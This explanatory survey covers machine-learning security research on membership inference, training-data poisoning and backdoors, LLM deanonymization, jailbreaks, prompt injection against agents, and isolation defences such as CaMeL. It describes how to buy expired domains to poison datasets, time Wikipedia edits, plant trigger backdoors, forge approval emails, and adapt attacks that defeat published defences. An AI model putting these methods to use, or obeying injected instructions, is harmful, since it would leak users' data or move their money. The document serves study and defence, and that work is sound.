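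These methods leave many authors unable to prove that a model was trained on their work. Hidden strings and watermarks help only authors who added them in advance, and extraction works only on text the model has memorized. If a book was unmarked and no passage can be extracted from the model, its author would need other evidence, such as the company's own records.

### How averages hide the people most at risk

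Tramèr's group found similar mistakes in tests of privacy defences. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data but protects everyone else perfectly. It passes the usual tests on a large enough dataset because one victim barely changes the average.

The same happens with real data. They measured LiRA's success on each image separately, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified 4% of training images overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images were odd or mislabelled, such as a ship on land or a person labelled "truck". A model cannot get these right from general patterns, so it memorizes them.

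Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so the researchers planted 500 deliberately vulnerable images and trained only 64 models. They adapted their attacks to each of five defences and found 2 to more than 50 times as much leakage as the usual averages showed. Against one defence, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, the attack identified 72.2% of the planted images, although that defence looked like one of the most private on average.

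They compared the five with differentially private training. Its formal guarantee is that, if datasets D and D′ differ in one person's data, then for any set S of possible trained models

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

plus, in the usual version, a tiny allowance for failure. A small ε gives strong protection: at ε = 0.1 no probability can change by more than about 11%. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each example on every training step and adds random noise, which normally costs accuracy.

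Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ε was above 100 million, so the formal guarantee was worthless, but rival defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much in practice. This is good evidence that DP-SGD is a useful practical defence, though without the guarantee that makes differential privacy attractive. The comparison covered only one image dataset, and DP-SGD failed to protect the planted images when the researchers pushed it to about 92% accuracy.

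Many developers avoid that loss of accuracy by training first on public web data and applying differential privacy only to a smaller private dataset. In a 2022 paper with Gautam Kamath and Carlini, Tramèr objected to calling the result "private", because people's sensitive information also appears on the public web, often without their consent. A model that outputs this information would still have a privacy guarantee, which could mislead the public about what the guarantee covers.

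### Planting material in training data

In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen material in a model's training data to change what the model does. Most earlier research assumed that the attacker could get the material there. Carlini, Jagielski, Tramèr and colleagues found two ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

The first exploits the fact that many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, and by then some of the domain names have expired. An attacker who buys them can serve any image under the original caption. In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of either of two collections, each with hundreds of millions of images, for $60 a year. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a collection, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers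 bought some expired domains to count downloads, but served no images from them.

The second attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even after volunteers reverse it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without editing any pages themselves, that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Limits on how fast one user can edit would probably reduce that share in practice.

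They found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. Six of the ten image collections they studied now publish cryptographic fingerprints, so a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. This check blocks the attack but also discards many harmless files. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their originals exactly. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until volunteers had reviewed recent edits.

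Poisoned training data may stop affecting a model once it has been trained further to be a helpful and safe chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this by training models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. An attacker could plausibly poison that much of the text through Wikipedia alone. Three of the attacks were backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger phrase.

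| Attack | Intended effect | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after the trigger | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction | Repeats private instructions after the trigger | Survived; beat a handmade attack on clean models above 1 billion parameters |
| Belief manipulation | Favours a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |
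| Jailbreak | Obeys harmful requests after the trigger | No measurable loss of safety |

The denial-of-service attack survived even when poisoned data made up only 0.001% of the total. Without the trigger, the models poisoned this way produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. Belief manipulation is more worrying in one respect, because it needs no trigger and could affect anyone who asks about the targeted subject.

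The jailbreak result differs from the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team added their backdoors later, by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. But Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5% of the usual amount of text, and the models often produced garbled answers after the jailbreak trigger. A more capable model might have learned the jailbreak behavior properly.

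Later work suggests that measuring poison as a percentage of the training data understates the danger. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If it also holds for bigger models, adding more clean data does not dilute the poison. However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that such studies looked only at the text chatbots write, and investigates whether poison can also make an AI agent take a harmful action.

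Poisoning can also make a model leak other people's data. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Reza Shokri and colleagues added mislabelled copies of a target item to the training set. The model could then fit the real item only by memorizing it as an exception, which made the item's presence in the training set easy to detect. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the data made privacy attacks 10 to 100 times as effective. When several organisations pool their data, one dishonest member could therefore expose the others' records.

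### Language models as tools for the attacker

A language model can threaten the privacy of people whose data it never memorized. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, with Tramèr as last author, used models to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Their system extracts clues such as jobs, places and interests from a person's posts, searches for similar profiles, and has a model reason about the best candidates. It makes a guess only if it is confident enough.

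In the best case, the system identified 68% of people (its recall) while 90% of its guesses were right (its precision). The best method without a language model identified almost nobody. When the system matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles at 99% precision, its recall was 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for the older method. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step; without it, recall was 4.4%. In a separate test, an agent with web access identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users for $1 to $4 each.

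The researchers chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the matches. They removed the links and other direct identifiers before testing, but people trying to hide would probably reveal less. Matching accounts across Reddit's film communities was also much harder, with 2.8% recall at 99% precision. But the agent appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who were meant to be anonymous in partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, though the team could not be certain of the matches.

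A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the work now costs less. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users have long relied on such investigations being too expensive to carry out on everyone.

In 2025 Carlini, Tramèr and others made a similar argument about crime. Because skilled labour is expensive, hackers have had good reason to look for flaws in software with millions of users and to make the same ransom demand of every victim. Language models make it worthwhile to search less popular programs for flaws that are easier to find, then read each victim's files for something to exploit. In a test on the published emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, a model working alone found evidence of an executive's affair that a criminal could have used for blackmail. Some of the attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but Carlini, Tramèr and their colleagues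 expected them to become more attractive as models got cheaper.

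## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the case for secure system design

People also attack language models directly, in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads. A jailbreak usually produces text, but an injection can make an agent send the user's files to a stranger or move the user's money.

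In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether alignment training holds up against someone who searches for the worst possible input. It seemed to at first, because two existing text attacks that could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation made Vicuna, an aligned open model, produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases.

To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2 that were known to have a solution. The better attack solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore no evidence that Vicuna was safe.

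Attacks using images gave clearer results. Pixel values can change gradually, so projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, also works on language models that accept images. It succeeded every time against four versions of such models. The harmful output was mild, and the test checked only whether it contained a word from a list of toxic words. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would work on text-only models too. A month later, Andy Zou and others published such an attack, known as GCG.

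### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues first released their position paper in 2025 under a milder title, and had renamed it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* by the time it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

A harmful answer has no formal definition, unlike a wrong label. Attackers also face no limit like ε. They can type anything, hold a long conversation or, if the model is open, retrain it. It is also unclear what counts as an attack, since asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no weakness.

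Harm has no formula, so an attack algorithm has no precise objective to maximise. Text is also made of discrete tokens, which makes gradients a poor guide, and people still find better attacks by hand than algorithms do. The lack of good automated attacks also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs a steady supply of strong new ones. Developers of language models mostly train against attacks they already know.

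Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, which makes evaluations less reliable. Many such judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly without being much safer. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so outsiders often cannot repeat an earlier test.

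Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. They say this may be right, but think narrow, well-defined problems are still the better route to scientific understanding. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than misclassification, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. A third is that layers of filters might make failures rare enough. They agree that these layers protect users, but warn that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

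The remaining objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The paper concedes that this is generally true, but says that the improvement is in average cases and that worst-case security has barely changed. This claim is easier to defend than the one in the paper's title.

### What a jailbreak obtains

The aim of unlearning for safety is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak can't extract it. Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of one training example so completely that the model was indistinguishable from one that had never trained on it. For safety, developers instead try to remove a whole subject, such as bioweapons, while keeping related biology, and nobody can define exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

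In 2024 Jakub Łucki, Rando, Tramèr and others tested unlearning methods with adaptive attacks and recovered most of the knowledge the methods had supposedly removed. The models had become worse at producing it, but it was still in their parameters. Some of the attacks required white-box access, so the result matters most for models that anyone can download.

A successful jailbreak may also make a model's answers less accurate. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Kristina Nikolić, Tramèr and others, used harmless questions with known answers. The researchers trained models to refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them, and graded their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, although the drop varied widely between attacks. Counting every non-refusal as a success therefore exaggerates the danger. The drop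 in accuracy is less reassuring for prompt injection, because a hijacked agent needs to do only one thing correctly, such as sending an email.

### A simulated workplace for agents

Prompt injection is also easier to measure. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. They wrote 97 tasks for an agent, such as paying a bill, and paired them with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker, to make 629 security cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see what the agent did, because a language model acting as judge might follow the same injected instructions.

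AgentDojo reports usefulness and security separately because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. It measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they attempted it. In the Slack tasks, 92% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, but an attack that required it to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details never did.

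AgentDojo also allows a rough check on whether newer models are safer. The best single injection wording tested in 2024 hijacked GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a stronger method, in which one model repeatedly rewrites an injection in response to the target's behaviour. It succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model, but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. The two studies used different selections of tasks, but GPT-5 seems much harder to hijack than GPT-4o. This is progress, but it falls well short of security, because the success rate against GPT-5 rose to 30% with four independent attempts.

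### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, much as the 2020 study had tested thirteen defences for image classifiers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues attacked them in four ways. The first method used gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce better attacks. The third kept the most promising attacks and had a model suggest variations on them. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

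For each defence, they picked the attack method they thought most likely to work, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the figure rose to 96% against an adaptive search.

| Defence | How it should work | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
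| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The MELON results show why it matters to adapt attacks to the defence. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it read. A search for injections succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about MELON. When it was given full details of the defence, it found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and success rose to 95%.

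Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested each defence on its own. They still consider detectors useful against casual attackers.

On a selected subset of cases, the human participants collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, though this compares hundreds of people with one algorithm. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger attacker models write better injections, although some safety-trained models refuse to help. In 2026, automated attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against leading models in tests of email assistants and agents' memories. Those tests included no human attackers, so it remains unclear whether automated attacks now match human ones.

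### CaMeL: security outside the model

These failures have led Tramèr and his collaborators to work on limiting what an agent can do when its model is fooled. In a simple version of this idea included in AgentDojo, the agent chose the tools it needed before reading anything untrusted and gave up the rest. An agent asked to summarise email could then read messages but not send them. This defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It cannot help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases, or when the agent must read something before it knows which tools it needs.

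*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Tramèr and others, introduced CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, traces the problem to models receiving trusted requests and untrusted text in a single stream. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he explains that CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to separate them by using two models.

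Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that its name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. A planning model sees only this request, never the notes, and writes a short program along these lines:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
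send_email(to=address, attachment=fetch(name))
```

The reader is a second model, which reads the notes but has no tools. If the notes contain an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no deletion step and the reader cannot add one.

The attacker could still replace Bob's address with a false one. Two separate models would not prevent this, since the reader would return the false address and the program would use it. CaMeL therefore runs the program through an interpreter that labels every value with its source and with who may see it. The address came from the notes, so it is labeled untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that documents may go only to known contacts. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter blocks the email or requires the user's approval. Injected instructions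 cannot override this decision because no model makes it.

### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

This protection makes agents less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much lower completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL's code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

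Part of that difference may come from the set-up. The planning model must write its program before it sees any results, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that adding descriptions of these formats was necessary for reasonable performance, and treats adding them as a modest one-time job.

The policies are essential to CaMeL's security. In reruns described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks of one type got past CaMeL on one model when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Without the checks, the planning model could even undo the separation. When the user asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely, it wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained.

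Someone also has to write and maintain those policies. Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start agreeing to everything, and the CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even though an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste it in. Information can also leak indirectly. If the number of times a program fetches a web page equals a secret number, anyone who can count the visits learns the secret. Isolation also does not ensure that the reader's answers are true. Text in a hotel listing could still cause the reader to recommend that hotel without triggering any forbidden action.

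A broader 2025 paper, with co-authors from ETH, Google, Microsoft and Tramèr's company Invariant Labs, offers several designs based on the same trade-off. Its central idea, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is to restrict agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. Such restrictions suit a company that needs an agent for one job better than a person who wants a general assistant.

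### Agents that use screens and remember

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to isolate, because it normally sees the result of each click before choosing the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which Tramèr co-authored, describes a system in which the planning model writes out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. A separate vision model then reports what is on the screen, and the program follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and it improved the results of some small open models.

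The attacker cannot add steps to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They also altered an advertisement's pixels to mislead the vision model, as in the attacks on image classifiers. Policies are little help here because an interpreter can recognise an email to a stranger but not the effect of a click at certain coordinates.

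Attackers can also exploit an agent's long-term memory. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), including Tramèr, tested an attack in which an agent reads one malicious email and stores its instructions there. Nothing visible happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject, perhaps weeks later. The agent then emails the details to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini and up to 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory.

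Four defences reduced the attack success rate to 0–5% in most set-ups. The strictest stopped every attack by blocking all outgoing messages once a session had handled untrusted material. But it also prevents the assistant from reading an email and replying to it, which is much of what people want an email assistant for. Another defence stores only the user's own messages in memory. With one common type of memory, this cut the success rate against Gemini from 85% to 5%, but the assistant then forgot most of its own earlier suggestions.

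### Why agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data does not address the real difficulty. For example, if an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it, the agent has to judge whether the approval is genuine. An agent that ignores all claims in emails will also ignore real approvals.

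They compare two situations, one where the request is legitimate and one where an attacker has forged it. Both look identical to the agent, so it must act with the same probability, p, in each. The attack then succeeds with probability p and the agent wrongly blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other.

The proof applies only if the two situations are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that such pairs always exist. An agent could tell the situations apart by verifying a cryptographic signature, checking company records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their case that such pairs always will exist on a prediction that more independent agents will meet more claims they cannot check.

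Their experiments show that current models judge such claims badly. They tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that was allowed to read messages but not send them. Ordinary emails claiming that the user had authorised a reply worked 0.67% of the time. When another model revised the emails after each failure, often by forging an earlier message from the user, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

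CaMeL should stop these attacks, because a program written for a read-only request would have no step for sending email. It would have more trouble with a user who says, "Deal with whatever my colleagues have approved." In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that existing tests rarely include tasks like this, where the agent must act on what it reads, which makes defences that shut out context look better than they are. They built a test with such tasks and tried eight defences on it, but none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.
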